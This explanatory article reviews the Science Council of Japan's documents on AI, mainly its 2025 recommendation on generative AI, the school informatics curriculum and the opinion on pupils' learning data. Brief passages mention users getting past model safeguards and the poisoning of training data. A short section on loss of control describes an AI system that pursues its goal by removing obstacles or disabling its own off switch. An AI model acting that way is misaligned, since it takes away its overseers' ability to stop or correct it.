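# The Science Council of Japan's recommendations and reports on artificial intelligence and society

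## The Science Council of Japan and its documents on AI

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, or the Council) represents Japanese scholars in every field, from literature to materials engineering. It advises the government and the public, and represents Japan in 42 international scientific bodies. *Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* (2025) is the Council's main text on artificial intelligence and a recommendation on how Japan can make wide use of generative AI while controlling the risks. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code after training on large amounts of data. A few other Council documents deal with AI in teaching, management and neighbouring fields. The documents share a common template, but some carry the authority of the whole Council and others only that of the specialists who wrote them.

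### Members, sections and committees

The Council began work in January 1949 under the jurisdiction of the prime minister. Scholars elected its members at first. From 1984 learned societies nominated them, and from 2005 sitting members chose their successors, a method called co-optation (Science Council of Japan, 2026). The 2005 reform also merged seven sections into three and added a second tier of associate members.

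In that form, which lasted until 30 September 2026, the Council had 210 members and about 2,000 associate members. Members served six years, and half of the seats were refilled every three years. The Council's numbered "terms" follow this three-year cycle. The 26th ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026.

Section I covers the humanities and social sciences, Section II the life sciences, and Section III the natural sciences and engineering. There are also 30 standing field committees. The Committee on Informatics, which covers computing and information science and comes under Section III, matters most for AI. Field committees are divided into subcommittees, which do much of the drafting. The life sciences alone had 79 subcommittees in the 26th term, according to the annual report the Science Council of Japan (2025) published in October. The Council also sets up temporary committees for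 problems that span several disciplines. It had five in 2025, and none was on AI. They covered disaster prevention, the sustainability research network Future Earth, the move to a carbon-neutral economy, the strength of Japanese research, and regional revival.

An Executive Board of 16 people (the president, three vice-presidents and the officers of the sections) meets monthly and runs the Council between general assemblies, which normally take place twice a year.

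### How a document comes about

The Council's *On the Procedure for Preparing Expressions of Views* (2021) distinguishes eight kinds of document, besides joint statements with foreign academies. Three of the eight are relevant here.

| Type | In whose name | What it is for | Who approves it | How it reaches the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (*teigen*) | The whole Council | Proposals from a broad viewpoint across disciplines | The Executive Board, after review by the committee on scientific advice | Letter from the president to every minister |
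| Opinion (*kenkai*) | A section, committee, subcommittee or the Young Academy (members under 45) | Proposals from a specialist viewpoint, or a range of views to start a debate | The committee on scientific advice, usually after review by a section | Office notice to the ministries |
| Report (*hōkoku*) | The same bodies as for an opinion | The results of a committee's deliberations | Usually the officers of a section | Office notice to the ministries |

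A subcommittee that wants to issue a recommendation first applies to the committee on scientific advice, which compares the topic with what the Council has published over the past ten years. The subcommittee then submits an outline, which the committee checks against seven questions, including whether a learned society could do the job instead, whether dissenting views get fair treatment, and whether the drafters have looked at the debate abroad. The committee can advise the subcommittee to settle for an opinion or a report, and the subcommittee can appeal to the Executive Board. While drafting, the subcommittee must exchange views with outsiders such as industry, officials and citizens' groups. The parent field committee reviews the draft, the committee on scientific advice reviews it again, usually with the help of a specialist from outside the Council, and the Board decides. A field committee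 that drafts a recommendation itself, as the Committee on Informatics did in 2025, submits it directly, so the draft goes through one fewer review.

Under the rules in force in early 2026, drafters must also submit a follow-up report between six months and a year after a recommendation or an opinion is published. A recommendation also requires an impact report within three years, so the impact report for the recommendation on generative AI is due by 27 February 2028. Documents issued as reports require neither. The Council set out these rules for the committee that planned its change of legal form.

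None of the three types has legal force, because they rest on the Council's internal rules, which cannot bind a minister. The law provides for a stronger instrument, the "recommendation to the government" (*kankoku*), which the president hands to the prime minister in person. The relevant article allows the Council to make one but does not require the government to follow it. Both *kankoku* and *teigen* are translated as "recommendation"; from here on, the word means *teigen*. The Council issued one *kankoku* in the 25th term, about its own future, and had issued none in the 26th by late August 2026, so it did not use its strongest instrument for AI in those six years.

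Until the end of 2021, a single committee or subcommittee wrote each *teigen* and issued it in its own name. The Council's *On Reviewing the Scientific Advice Function and "Recommendations" (Draft)* (2021) proposed to reserve the name for texts of the whole Council and to call the committees' texts "opinions". The change took effect on 1 January 2022, so a *teigen* from before that date is closer in standing to one of today's opinions.

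### The appointments dispute and the new legal form

Under the old law, the prime minister appointed the Council's members. In 2020, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the scholars the Council had nominated. The Council called for a solution in April 2021 but did not get one. In 2025, committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, were still telling the government to explain the refusal to the public.

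The dispute soon widened from six people to the whole institution. In December 2022 the Cabinet Office published a reform plan, and within weeks the Council asked it to reconsider. In December 2023 the government decided to turn the Council from a state organ into a corporation. The cabinet approved a bill on 7 March 2025, and the Diet passed it without amendment on 11 June as Act No. 70 of 2025. The new Council began on 1 October 2026. Shimbun Akahata's *Science Council Becomes a Corporation* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, describes the first assembly that day, which elected Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor of Osaka University, as president. Before the vote, he had promised to protect the independence of scholarship.

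The law's wording on the Council's power to advise changed little. The old Article 5 listed six kinds of matter on which the Council could make recommendations to the government, including the training of researchers and the use of science in administration. The new Article 39 replaces the list with "important matters" of scholarship, which is at least as broad. Article 38 keeps the government's right to consult the Council, and Article 37 keeps the Council's general duty to deliberate, which was the basis for its opinions and reports under the old law. Under the old Article 3, the Council carried out its duties "independently", but the matching sentence in Article 37 omits that word.

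The Council worried mostly about the institutional arrangements surrounding its advice. The prime minister now appoints its auditors. It must draw up medium-term and yearly plans, and an evaluation committee in the Cabinet Office has input on them. According to a statement adopted by the general assembly in April 2025, many members worried that the bill did not meet two of the five conditions the Council considers essential to a national academy, which were independence from the government in its activities and autonomy in choosing members. The assembly asked the Diet to deliberate carefully and consider amendments. Some members also feared losing a channel to policymakers, because the bill did not make the heads of bodies outside the state administration eligible for a seat on the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the government's central panel on science policy.

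However, the new Council has up to 250 members and appoints them itself, so a prime minister can no longer strike names from the list as Suga did (although outsiders took part in choosing the first 125 newcomers). The two Diet committees also attached resolutions asking the government to respect the Council's independence and the substance of its formal advice, and the upper house's version adds that auditors and evaluators should keep out of the academic content. These resolutions do not bind the government, so their value will depend on how it acts in practice, and there was very little to judge that by at the end of 2026.

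### Which documents deal with AI

The table covers the 25th and 26th terms, from October 2020 to September 2026. Dates and titles for the 26th term come from the Council's index of documents for that term, and the names of most issuing bodies come from its lists of opinions and reports. The date given for the 25th term is the date of approval. The other dates are publication dates, except for the joint statement, which is listed by the date of the meeting.

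| Date | Title | Type | Issuing body | Term | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2023 | On Statistics Teaching within University Education in Mathematics, Data Science and AI | Opinion | Committee on Mathematical Science, Subcommittee on Mathematical Statistics | 25th | Named in the title |
| 27 February 2025 | Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI | Recommendation | The Council; the Committee on Informatics drafted it | 26th | Sole subject |
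| May 2025 | Advanced Technologies and Data Security | G7 academies' statement | The national academies of the G7 countries | 26th | Wider subject: advanced technology |
| 11 May 2026 | Changing How Managers and Management Specialists Are Trained in the Age of AI | Opinion | Not named in the term index | 26th | Named in the title |
| 12 May 2026 | Design Guidelines for the Informatics Curriculum, from Primary to Higher Education (2nd edition) | Report | Committee on Informatics, Subcommittee on Informatics Education | 26th | Wider subject: computing education |
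| 30 July 2026 | Towards Further Use of Educational Data | Opinion | Joint subcommittee of the Committees on Informatics and on Psychology and Education Studies | 26th | Wider subject: data on pupils |

The G7 academies' statement is easy to miss because the term index omits it. The national academies issue these statements jointly to advise the G7 leaders before their summit, and the Council's rules give them the same treatment as a *kankoku*. The Council's president therefore handed the 2025 statement to Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister. The recommendation on generative AI ranked lower in protocol and required only a letter to each minister.

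The table omits some related documents. A temporary committee of the 25th term produced an opinion on the ethics and law of automated driving in May 2023 and a recommendation on its introduction that September, but both concern transport at least as much as AI. Nine field committees, including Informatics, backed an opinion of 10 September 2026 on data infrastructure for qualitative research in the humanities, but its subject is open science. The other opinions listed up to that date and the reports listed up to 7 September do not have "AI" in their titles either.

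AI was a small part of the Council's output. Between October 2023 and 28 August 2026 it published 9 recommendations, 20 opinions and 22 reports, and two of those 51 titles mention AI. In the 25th term, one of 72 titles did. Titles are a crude measure, since a text on research policy or medicine can discuss AI at length without naming it in the title, but they do show where a committee declared AI to be its subject.

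The Committee on Informatics helped produce three of the five documents on AI that the Council issued on its own, and a fourth document came from mathematical statistics. The Committees on Law and on Philosophy do not appear on any of them, though lawyers or philosophers may still have worked on the 2025 recommendation. In the humanities, Section I held a public symposium in Hakodate in August 2025 on what dialogue means in the age of AI, but it did not lead to a document of this kind.

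The documents' dates reflect the Council's calendar as much as events in AI. Committees tend to publish at the end of their term, and 30 of the 37 opinions of the 25th term date from its last month. The three documents of May to July 2026 follow the same pattern. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, ten months before the 25th term ended, but no title from that term refers to generative AI.

The 2025 recommendation is the exception because the Council's leadership put generative AI on a short list of urgent topics, alongside quantum technology, food regulation and carbon neutrality. The Council's action plan for the 26th term also called for faster advice. The recommendation was the second of nine that term and appeared less than halfway through it. A government expert panel on the Council's future was already waiting for it in December 2024. On the day it came out, 27 February 2025, the Council's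 president also issued a statement on the bill to turn the Council into a corporation. The cabinet approved the bill eight days later.

All six documents therefore come from the old Council. The new Council had made no public statement on AI by early December 2026, though on 8 October, in the first month of the 27th term, its president issued a statement congratulating Kenso Soai on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry on the Council's behalf.

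## The 2025 recommendation on generative AI

The Committee on Informatics drafted the Science Council of Japan's *Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* (2025). The Committee's ten members all came from Section III, which covers science and engineering. Shinji Shimojo, a professor at Aomori University, chaired it. Sadao Kurohashi, who heads the National Institute of Informatics, was one of its two secretaries and presented the text to the Executive Board. Another 23 people contributed, including professors from the law schools of Hitotsubashi, Kobe and Kyoto universities and staff of companies such as SB Intuitions, Preferred Networks and NTT.

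Seven of the 23 drafters also held posts at NII. The institute leads LLM-jp, a project that builds language models that work well in Japanese and, according to the Council's slides of July 2024, publishes everything, including its failures. The recommendation calls for state support for open research of this kind and for a series of symposia that NII helps to run. The advice may well be right, since outsiders cannot inspect most of the largest models, but NII stood to gain from it and the text contains no declaration of interests. In October 2025 Hiroyasu Iso, a vice-president of the Council, told its general assembly that foreign academies always publish such declarations and that the Council would consider guidelines for its next term.

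### Timetable and scope

The Committee discussed the recommendation's structure in April 2024, an outline in July and a full draft on 22 October. Kurohashi's July slides listed publication for the end of November, but three rounds of review took four months and the Board approved the text in February 2025. Ten months was fast for the Council. According to the Council's record of the October 2025 assembly, Kurohashi recalled that reporters at the press conference still asked why it had taken so long. He pointed to the work of backing each claim with evidence.

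The July outline had three groups of proposals, on operation, development and literacy. The Committee later added a fourth, on institutions. The outline had also reserved space for the point on autonomous weapons from the G7 academies' 2024 statement on AI, but the final text excludes military uses.

The Council's full Japanese text is 45 pages long, and the proposals take up five of them. The Committee wrote it mainly between August and October 2024 and confined it to problems in cyberspace, so it does not cover self-driving cars, factory automation or medical robots. However, one proposal on security deals with models that control cars and robots.

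### Risks, barriers and requirements

The Committee lists five threats. Models produce false information, partly because they generate each word by probability and partly because their training data contain errors. They produce fake pictures and voices convincing enough for fraud and propaganda, such as the false images of flooding in Shizuoka that spread in 2022. They may give dangerous knowledge, such as information about chemical or biological weapons, to a user who gets past the safeguards. They can leak secrets from their training data or from users' questions. Finally, criminals can use them to write code for attacks on banks or traffic control, or can attack the models themselves by planting bad data in the training material.

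The Committee mostly identifies open questions in law and ethics. It considers training on copyrighted works generally lawful in Japan, but says output may infringe copyright if it both resembles an existing work and draws on it. Lawyers disagree on whether the work's presence in the training data is enough for the output to count as drawing on it. A false answer about a real person could be defamation if the model repeats it whenever someone asks. An imitation of a singer's voice may violate the singer's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The Committee doubts that the law should treat developers of coding models as accessories when users commit crimes with the code, given how much useful software such models write. It also worries about practices that may be legal, such as imitations of an artist's style that discourage the artist, or chatbots that mimic the dead and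 change how people think about death.

Building a large model in Japan requires money, people and data. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled every six months since 2012, or 16-fold every two years. The computing power that a given sum buys only doubles in that time, so spending has to grow eightfold every two years. The Committee cites estimates of $78 million for one training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Large machines also break down often. If each processor fails once a year, a cluster of 365 stops about once a day. Few people know both AI and high-performance computing well enough to deal with this, and training is too expensive for anyone to learn by trial and error. Good text from the web is also running short. Japanese is at a further disadvantage because a foreign model may split each character missing from its vocabulary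 into three pieces.

The Committee then sets out eight requirements for models:

- accuracy and usefulness
- controllability, including obedience to instructions
- safety
- fairness
- robustness against attack
- transparency about the software, the data and the model's workings
- explainability, with clear responsibility when something goes wrong
- economical use of computing power, data, electricity and money

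Their meaning depends on the use. If asked for Japan's highest mountain, a quiz program should answer only "Mount Fuji", while a chatbot should probably add the height and location.

The requirements also conflict with one another. A system that never answers would be the safest, but it would be useless. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous in a public chatbot but may help a chemist with research. Full transparency helps attackers, and larger models tend to be more accurate but use more resources. The Committee gives no general rule for balancing the requirements and leaves the decision to those who build and run each application. It concedes that fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer well and refuse harmful requests, can never guarantee accuracy or safety. It therefore wants filters around the model, simulated attacks before release, and someone who is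 clearly responsible for failures.

### Work and the labour shortage

The case for using AI is based largely on Japan's shortage of workers and long working hours. According to the Committee, earlier reforms tried to cut hours but did little to reduce the amount of work. Generative AI can take over some of the research, paperwork and data entry in offices. It also lets ordinary employees program or work in several languages, skills that used to be rare, and it can shield call-centre staff from abusive customers.

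The Committee expects some jobs to disappear, especially in customer support and data entry, and thinks lawyers and creative workers will need new skills. It expects less automation in farming, manufacturing, medicine and care, where physical work is central, and thinks the market value of that labour will rise. But if AI helps least with physical work, it will ease a shortage of carers or farm workers mainly if displaced office workers move into those jobs. The Committee does not discuss how many would or could do so, or estimate how many jobs will be lost or hours saved. It calls for retraining and a fair distribution of AI's benefits, but proposes no measures on wages, working hours or unemployment.

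### The twelve proposals

The Committee wants Japan to lead the world in designing a society where people and AI coexist. It makes twelve proposals, in four groups of three.

| Group | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The state | Make generative AI a national strategy, with a budget and a research structure; support open projects |
| | The state and researchers, mostly by implication | Expand data, computing power and grants; open up public data; encourage industry to share data; work with researchers abroad |
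| | Developers, and Japan in international talks | Be open about training data and methods; write guidelines for design and evaluation; bring Japanese views into global rules |
| Operation | Developers and system providers | Detect and resist attacks; prove that nobody has tampered with a model |
| | Organisations that use AI, with their suppliers | Examine a model's properties and ethical effects beforehand; prepare to deal quickly with failures |
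| | Nobody named | Give priority to problems such as the environment and inequality |
| Institutions | Every business involved | Choose safeguards that fit its role and the risks it creates |
| | The government | Make rules in the open; give guidance; reform sanctions; provide quick redress |
| | Companies and their executives | Assess risks on their own initiative; disclose them; improve in response to feedback |
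| Education | Society as a whole | Retrain adults; train specialists; narrow the gap between cities and regions |
| | The state, schools and universities | Teach critical use of AI, problem-solving and creativity; keep revising curricula |
| | Scientists and industry | Learn to judge AI's answers; work across disciplines |

Japanese sentences can omit the subject, and the Committee often doesn't specify who should act. The English summary sometimes does. For example, it says "the Government" should make AI research a national priority, while the Japanese sentence names no one. The summary also makes the Committee seem more in favor of intervention than it is, because it repeats the advice not to leave AI's uses to the market alone but omits the full text's warning that rigid regulation can harm innovation.

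This warning underlies the third group, which is based on "agile governance". Under conventional regulation, lawmakers set detailed duties in advance and companies carry them out. The Committee thinks AI changes too fast, and its risks vary too much between uses, for this to work. It prefers short, repeated cycles in which each company judges its own risks, chooses safeguards, reports on them and revises them as users, officials and others respond. It would still use binding law alongside guidelines, but before adding a rule the government should ask whether the risk is serious enough to need one and whether the rule singles out AI unfairly. Hiroki Habuka, a research professor of law at Kyoto who also runs the company Smart Governance, presented this part at the Council's symposium in July 2025, according to the Council's programme.

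The Committee calls current education policy somewhat defensive and wants a national policy for active use of generative AI from primary school to university. It also lists reasons for caution, including cheating, heavy dependence on AI and weaker ties between students and teachers.

### An accident, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot makes up a figure for the safe dose of a medicine, and a customer who follows the advice ends up in hospital. One company trained the underlying model, another built the chatbot, and the pharmacy runs it.

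If all three had followed the recommendation, the first company would have been open about its data and training methods. The second would have listed the harms a medical chatbot can cause and tested for them. The pharmacy would have looked into the model's weaknesses with both suppliers before using it. All three would have told the government and the public about the risks and their safeguards, and acted on the responses.

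After the accident, the pharmacy and its suppliers have to react quickly, and an investigation begins. Investigators should try to understand how the whole system failed and how to improve it, instead of blaming only one person or company. The text does not specify who would investigate. Shimojo told the October 2025 assembly that legal experts had since suggested something like an accident investigation commission.

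The Committee suggests considering two ways to reduce companies' criminal liability and administrative fines so that they will share information, but it does not go as far as recommending either. A company that met a recognised standard might face no sanction. A company that handed over information and helped to find the cause might receive a lighter sanction or none. Neither the Japanese nor the English summary mentions these ideas, though they are probably the most contentious part of the text.

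The two exemptions also work against each other, because if the chatbot's maker already escapes punishment by meeting the standard, it gains nothing more by opening its records. A law could fix this by making cooperation a condition of both exemptions. Foreign developers are a harder problem. The Committee warns that Japanese law does not reach foreign models, and a developer that fears no sanction in Japan has no reason to cooperate in exchange for a lighter penalty.

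Finally, the injured customer should get compensation quickly and cheaply. The Committee does not say whether the companies, an insurer or a public fund would pay, or whether the customer would have to prove that someone was at fault, though these choices determine how quick and cheap the process can be.

### Which proposals can be checked

None of the twelve proposals gives a sum of money, a deadline or a task for a particular ministry, but a few are specific enough to check. Readers can check whether the government publishes its assessment of a planned rule at an early stage, and whether it enacts a law that reduces penalties for companies that help investigators. They can also check whether curricula cover the ethical, legal and social issues of AI, whether developers can prove that a model is unaltered, and whether the state supports NII's symposia.

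Other proposals are so vague that almost any outcome would satisfy them. For example, holding one more conference could count as strengthening the research community or promoting dialogue between disciplines. The call for a national strategy includes a budget but no amount, although the chapter on costs has figures that would allow a rough estimate. Kurohashi told the assembly that Japanese funding for home-grown models is several orders of magnitude below OpenAI's, so the amount matters. He had been more specific about copyright in his July 2024 slides, which suggested using only a third to a half of the material that raises concerns about authors' rights, and linking AI output to its sources. The final text drops the fraction and asks for careful consideration.

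This is partly because the Committee worked quickly. Nobuko Saigusa, the vice-president who had asked it for an early text, told the assembly that she wanted the text to start from what international bodies had already agreed, and that other committees could then go deeper. That was a sensible way to publish quickly, but it leaves little to measure in the impact report due in 2028.

### Human values and loss of control

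The Committee considers it extremely important that AI's decisions and actions fit human values. Since training largely determines how a model behaves, the Committee wants developers to be open about their data and methods. It is less clear about whose values should count. It notes that ideas of prejudice change with time and culture, and that heavy use of one model can spread that model's values through a society. It wants international rules to reflect Japanese thinking but does not say what that thinking is, though it does say that Japanese people feel close to robots and have relatively little resistance to living with AI. The three studies it cites for this appeared in 2017, 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

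The Committee also briefly discusses loss of control. An AI system pursuing a goal breaks it into smaller steps, which may include removing obstacles or disabling its own off switch. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals can lead to the same harmful steps. The Committee wants safeguards but admits that they can hardly cover every case. In one of its proposals, it warns that even a correctly specified goal can produce steps that conflict with human values, and it recommends guidelines, joint research and new technical methods in response.

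Both summaries leave out the off switch, so a reader of the English version would not know the Committee had raised it. In the full text, the Committee does not say when a system would be too dangerous to release, or who could order a shutdown. The G7 academies had expected more powerful systems to need public assurances of safety before deployment. The Committee supports simulated attacks before release, but none of its twelve proposals requires a public assurance of safety.

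### What has dated

Kurohashi was already updating the text for the assembly in October 2025, a year after the Committee had finished most of the writing. The recommendation treats AI that carries out an entire research project by itself as a grand challenge for the future. By April 2025, Kurohashi reported, a paper written entirely by a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI had passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. That autumn, a conference for AI-written research accepted about 50 of some 250 papers, and AI did the first round of reviews.

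The Committee expected AI to automate complex, non-routine computer work in the near future. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so companies and schools have had less time to adapt than the recommendation implies. The recommendation attributes AI progress mainly to bigger models and more data, an explanation that is also dated. Kurohashi's update added that reasoning had improved and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached the top level at lower cost than OpenAI. The description of Japan as relying on non-binding guidelines became outdated when the country's AI law took full effect in September 2025.

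The warning about invented facts has remained more accurate. Kurohashi said that letting models look up documents had made such errors much rarer but had not eliminated them. The Committee's view that robots would spread more slowly than software also remained accurate in October 2025. Kurohashi said then that robots could do housework on spoken instructions in impressive demonstrations but were not yet ready for sale.

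## Documents on education, research, ethics and work

In its 2025 recommendation, the Council asked schools to teach critical use of AI but didn't specify what pupils should learn at which age. A subcommittee of the Committee on Informatics addressed that question in May 2026. In July another group published advice on the data pupils generate when they study on a screen. The Council's advice on research policy includes only a short item on AI, and no document from the last two terms is about AI and employment.

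### What pupils should learn about AI

The Subcommittee on Informatics Education, chaired by Yasuichi Nakayama of the University of Electro-Communications, wrote the second edition of the Council's *Design Guidelines for the Informatics Curriculum*. An earlier subcommittee had described informatics as a university subject in 2016 but offered schools only general principles. The first edition of the guidelines, issued on 25 September 2020 in the last week of the Council's 24th term, gave schools more specific guidance.

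Japanese primary schools have no computing subject. Junior high schools cover computing within technology classes, and only high schools teach informatics as a separate subject. The guidelines therefore spread computing across lessons in Japanese, mathematics, social studies and other subjects. They are meant as a common standard for teachers and curriculum planners but, unlike the national curriculum, are not binding.

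The subcommittee sorts the material into 12 categories, each with three to six topics. Every topic has four learning goals, each tied to a stage between primary school and a university degree. The biggest change from 2020 is a new category on AI, which has three topics.

| Stage | Recognition and prediction | Generating text, images and programs | Ethics and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | – | Know that AI output can be hard to tell from human work | Think about what people do, what programs do, and why |
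| Junior high school | Know what AI recognition makes possible and how it affects society | Produce or improve work with AI; judge when to use it | – |
| High school, compulsory | Use machine learning to recognise images or sounds; know the problems of biased or identifiable data | Steer the output towards one's own purpose; know how to avoid algorithmic bias | Know the issues of reliability, fairness, privacy and responsibility; know which laws apply or might apply |
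| High school, optional | Apply machine learning to a problem of one's own | – | – |
| University | – | Know how generation works and use it on one's own problems | Examine uses of AI in the light of several ethical theories |

In one suggested lesson, junior high pupils ask a model for a text, check it closely, correct it, credit sources where necessary and publish the result under their own names. They then discuss whether this was a good use of AI. In a suggested high school lesson, pupils train a model and find out how hard it is to make it behave as they want. A suggested university lesson has students compare how utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care would judge the same use of AI.

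The rule for programming is that pupils may use AI as long as they understand the result. In junior high school they may use it to attempt programs they could not write alone, if they can follow how the code works and adjust it. In high school they may let AI find a mistake and propose a correction, but they should be able to explain what was wrong and why the correction works. This rule is sensible for short exercises but will be harder to apply as AI writes longer programs.

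Five of the twelve goals fall in the compulsory high school course, the last computing course for many pupils who go straight to work. The main text does not estimate how many lessons these goals would take. Junior high school pupils learn to generate essays and pictures but have no goal under AI ethics. A goal in the law and ethics category partly fills this gap by covering copyright and privacy in connection with AI.

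The subcommittee left the term "generative AI" out of its learning goals, reasoning that the technology is young and will change a lot, while the guidelines should last for years. The term still appears in the teaching notes for primary schools. The subcommittee is equally cautious about "digital transformation" and "digital citizenship". The second edition also says more about data science, design and taking part in society online, and one new goal asks high school pupils to consider what information technology does in a democracy.

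The education ministry had already begun discussing its next national curriculum, including a provisional "information" area in primary schools and a broader "information and technology" subject in junior high schools. The subcommittee met ministry officials in May and July 2025.

### Pupils' data and the earlier recommendation

Almost every Japanese pupil now has a school computer or tablet through a national programme called GIGA School. Digital textbooks and exercises record which pages pupils open and how they answer. The Council calls these records "learning data". Its wider term, "education data", also includes grades and sensor readings such as eye movements.

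*Towards Further Use of Educational Data*, an opinion the Council issued in July 2026, follows a recommendation of 30 September 2020, the last day of the 24th term, and a discussion record of September 2023. According to its cover page, the discussion record is not a formal statement of the Council. Hiroaki Ogata of Kyoto University chaired the joint subcommittee that wrote the opinion and was one of its secretaries for both earlier texts. He builds and studies systems that analyse learning data, and eight of the opinion's 39 references are to his own publications and presentations. Specialists often cite their own work when writing about their field, but this makes outside evidence more important.

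The subcommittee reports little progress since 2020. It rates ten items from the old recommendation and finds only one, devices and networks, in place nearly everywhere. Three exist in some areas, and six, including common data formats and ethics committees, hardly exist at all. Only 15% of local governments use dashboards that analyse education data, and use by pupils is about 11%.

The subcommittee's earlier impact report on the 2020 recommendation was more favorable. It lists the education ministry's expert panel on education data as an effect on policy, but the ministry set up that panel in July 2020, two months before the recommendation came out. It also counts a model data policy that a university association published 12 days after the recommendation. The scholars may well have influenced both in other ways (Ogata later sat on the ministry's panel), but the dates make it hard to credit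 the recommendation itself.

In 2020 the subcommittee wanted to collect learning data only in schools and universities, without linking one person's records across institutions. Its 2026 opinion proposes including nurseries, private tutoring and adult training, and linking the records to support a person throughout life. It gives the spread of AI as one reason, because software that combines generative AI with a pupil's history could adapt its help to that pupil.

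In a trial with 4,442 sixth-graders in Taiwan, an adaptive learning platform improved both mathematics results and pupils' ability to manage their own learning. In Uruguay, more frequent use of a national system correlated with better marks, but this may be because keen pupils use it more. The subcommittee also reports setbacks. In 2023, Sweden dropped its requirement for digital tools in the early years after reading scores fell and researchers warned about attention. South Korea's AI textbooks lost momentum in 2026 because of low use and worries about dependence and data leaks.

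The subcommittee concludes that schools should combine paper and screens according to age and subject, which seems fair. Its boldest proposal is a record that follows someone from nursery to work. None of the trials it cites tested such a record, so the case for it rests mostly on plausibility.

In a 2023 survey, 80% to 89% of parents and 69% to 82% of teachers favoured the use of learning data, depending on whether schools, families, the state or companies would use it.

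### Safeguards for pupils

The subcommittee proposes several limits on the use of pupils' data:

- Neither the state nor a single company should control the identifiers that link a pupil's records.
- Companies that supply school software should not keep the data to themselves.
- Consent should be free and informed, and consent alone should not make every use acceptable.
- Pupils should have the right to choose a different path from the one AI suggests.
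- A person should make the final decision when software flags a child as possibly needing help.
- Eye movements, speech and video should stay in research projects with strict ethical review for now.

If an AI tutor recommends that a student repeat fractions based on her answers, the subcommittee wants her to have enough information about the recommendation to make her own choice. Its explanation of the right to education implies that the software's advice should not override her wishes. The advice has greater consequences if software uses the same record to recommend a school. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based only on automated processing. Japan has no such rule. The subcommittee asks the country to examine the problem but does not propose a specific law.

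Some of the proposals are in tension with these limits. The subcommittee thinks that combining school data with records of medical visits, police consultations and welfare could help find children in trouble earlier. In 2020 it had excluded illness, bullying and abuse from nationwide data sharing. It now says the combined data should be used only for individual support and statistics, and warns that the software will miss some children and wrongly flag others. A wrong flag could stay on a child's record for a long time if the records are linked for life.

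The subcommittee recognises this danger and wants learners to be able to withhold parts of their history, for example to make a fresh start. But a school or employer might treat a gap in the record as a bad sign, so the right to withhold would need a rule against penalising people who use it, which the opinion does not propose.

It also leaves open who would run the system. The subcommittee rejects state control of identifiers but says that a common ID such as the national My Number card could link data from schools and tutors, and that one national platform would cost less than many local ones. These aims could perhaps all be met if a separate body held the identifiers, but the subcommittee leaves the design for further discussion.

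It suggests putting the safeguards into practice through a public pledge by companies, a catalogue of approved apps, ethics committees for local education boards, and ministry guidelines. Companies could ignore most of these without breaking a law. It also says the government should consider penalties for breaking the rules on reusing anonymised data.

### AI in research policy

The government sets its research policy in five-year Basic Plans. The Science Council of Japan's *Recommendations for the 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* appeared on 28 November 2024, three months before the recommendation on generative AI. The Subcommittee on Academic Systems drafted most of it in the Council's 26th term, under Kazuhiro Hayashi of the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy. Sadao Kurohashi, a drafter of the later recommendation on AI, also contributed.

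The subcommittee is mainly worried about the state of Japanese research. Fewer students start doctorates, the young population is shrinking, and how public money is divided affects which fields can grow. The subcommittee wants better careers for researchers and a balance between basic funding and competitive grants. It groups AI with climate change and pandemics as rapid changes whose effects could not have been foreseen from past experience.

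Only one of the 19 items in the English summary is specifically about AI. It recommends competitive AI research that looks ahead to future developments, a framework for using AI safely in society, and laws that work internationally. A separate item recommends a stronger response to the ethical, legal and social issues that research raises. The summary gives no budget or responsible ministry for the AI item, so the item works better as a statement of priorities than as a plan.

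The subcommittee regards knowledge and data as public goods and wants researchers, companies, officials and citizens to share them more widely. It proposes a national strategy for persistent identifiers, permanent codes that let people find a paper, dataset or researcher even after a web address changes. It also wants more research on how science itself works.

The subcommittee also warns that foreign interference and the use of information without permission or reciprocity threaten academic freedom and national security. It asks researchers to protect the integrity of their work as they open it up. Open data can help Japanese AI developers who lack training material, but foreign developers can use the same data. The summary doesn't specify how much research and data should be open.

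### Statements signed with foreign academies

The G7 academies signed "Artificial Intelligence and Society" in April 2024, ten months before the Council issued its own recommendation. The G7 document's points on autonomous weapons and on public assurances of safety have no counterpart in the Council's twelve proposals of 2025, so the Council has endorsed them only jointly with the other academies. The G20 academies also addressed AI in a joint statement in July 2024.

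AI has been less prominent in the joint statements since then. The Council's annual report describes the G7 academies' meeting in Ottawa in May 2025, where panels discussed advanced technologies and data security, sustainable migration, and climate action and health. The G20 academies discussed climate change and well-being that September.

In May 2026 the G7 academies met in Paris and adopted statements on large satellite constellations, the Arctic, and brain and mental health, according to the Council's secretariat. AI was not a separate theme.

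This probably reflects how the academies work more than a loss of Japanese interest. The academy of the summit's host country usually leads in choosing the subjects and drafting the text. A subcommittee of the Council then reviews the draft, with one specialist leading on each subject. In 2026 the specialists were a space engineer, a polar scientist and a psychiatrist. The Council can argue for changes, but a joint statement is a compromise between seven academies, and readers cannot tell which of them wanted a given sentence. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what Japanese scholars in particular think.

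### Ethics and work in the Council's own documents

The Council's own advice on AI ethics is spread across the 2025 recommendation, the twelve learning goals, the opinion on pupils' data and the 2023 opinion on automated driving. No document of the 25th or 26th term has the general ethics of AI as its stated subject. The opinion on pupils' data probably draws on the widest range of disciplines, because a subcommittee on children's rights, which includes the Committees on Law and on Philosophy, helped with it.

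The Council's list of opinions from the summer of 2026 also includes some by other committees on ethics, though not under the heading of AI, such as one on ethical decisions in the care of newborns and one on using classic texts in moral education.

The Council issued no document devoted to AI and employment in these two terms. An August 2026 opinion by an economics subcommittee deals with work-life balance, and the May opinion on managers is about training. The labour chapter of the 2025 recommendation is therefore still the Council's main statement on AI and jobs, which is little for a body that includes economists, lawyers and sociologists.

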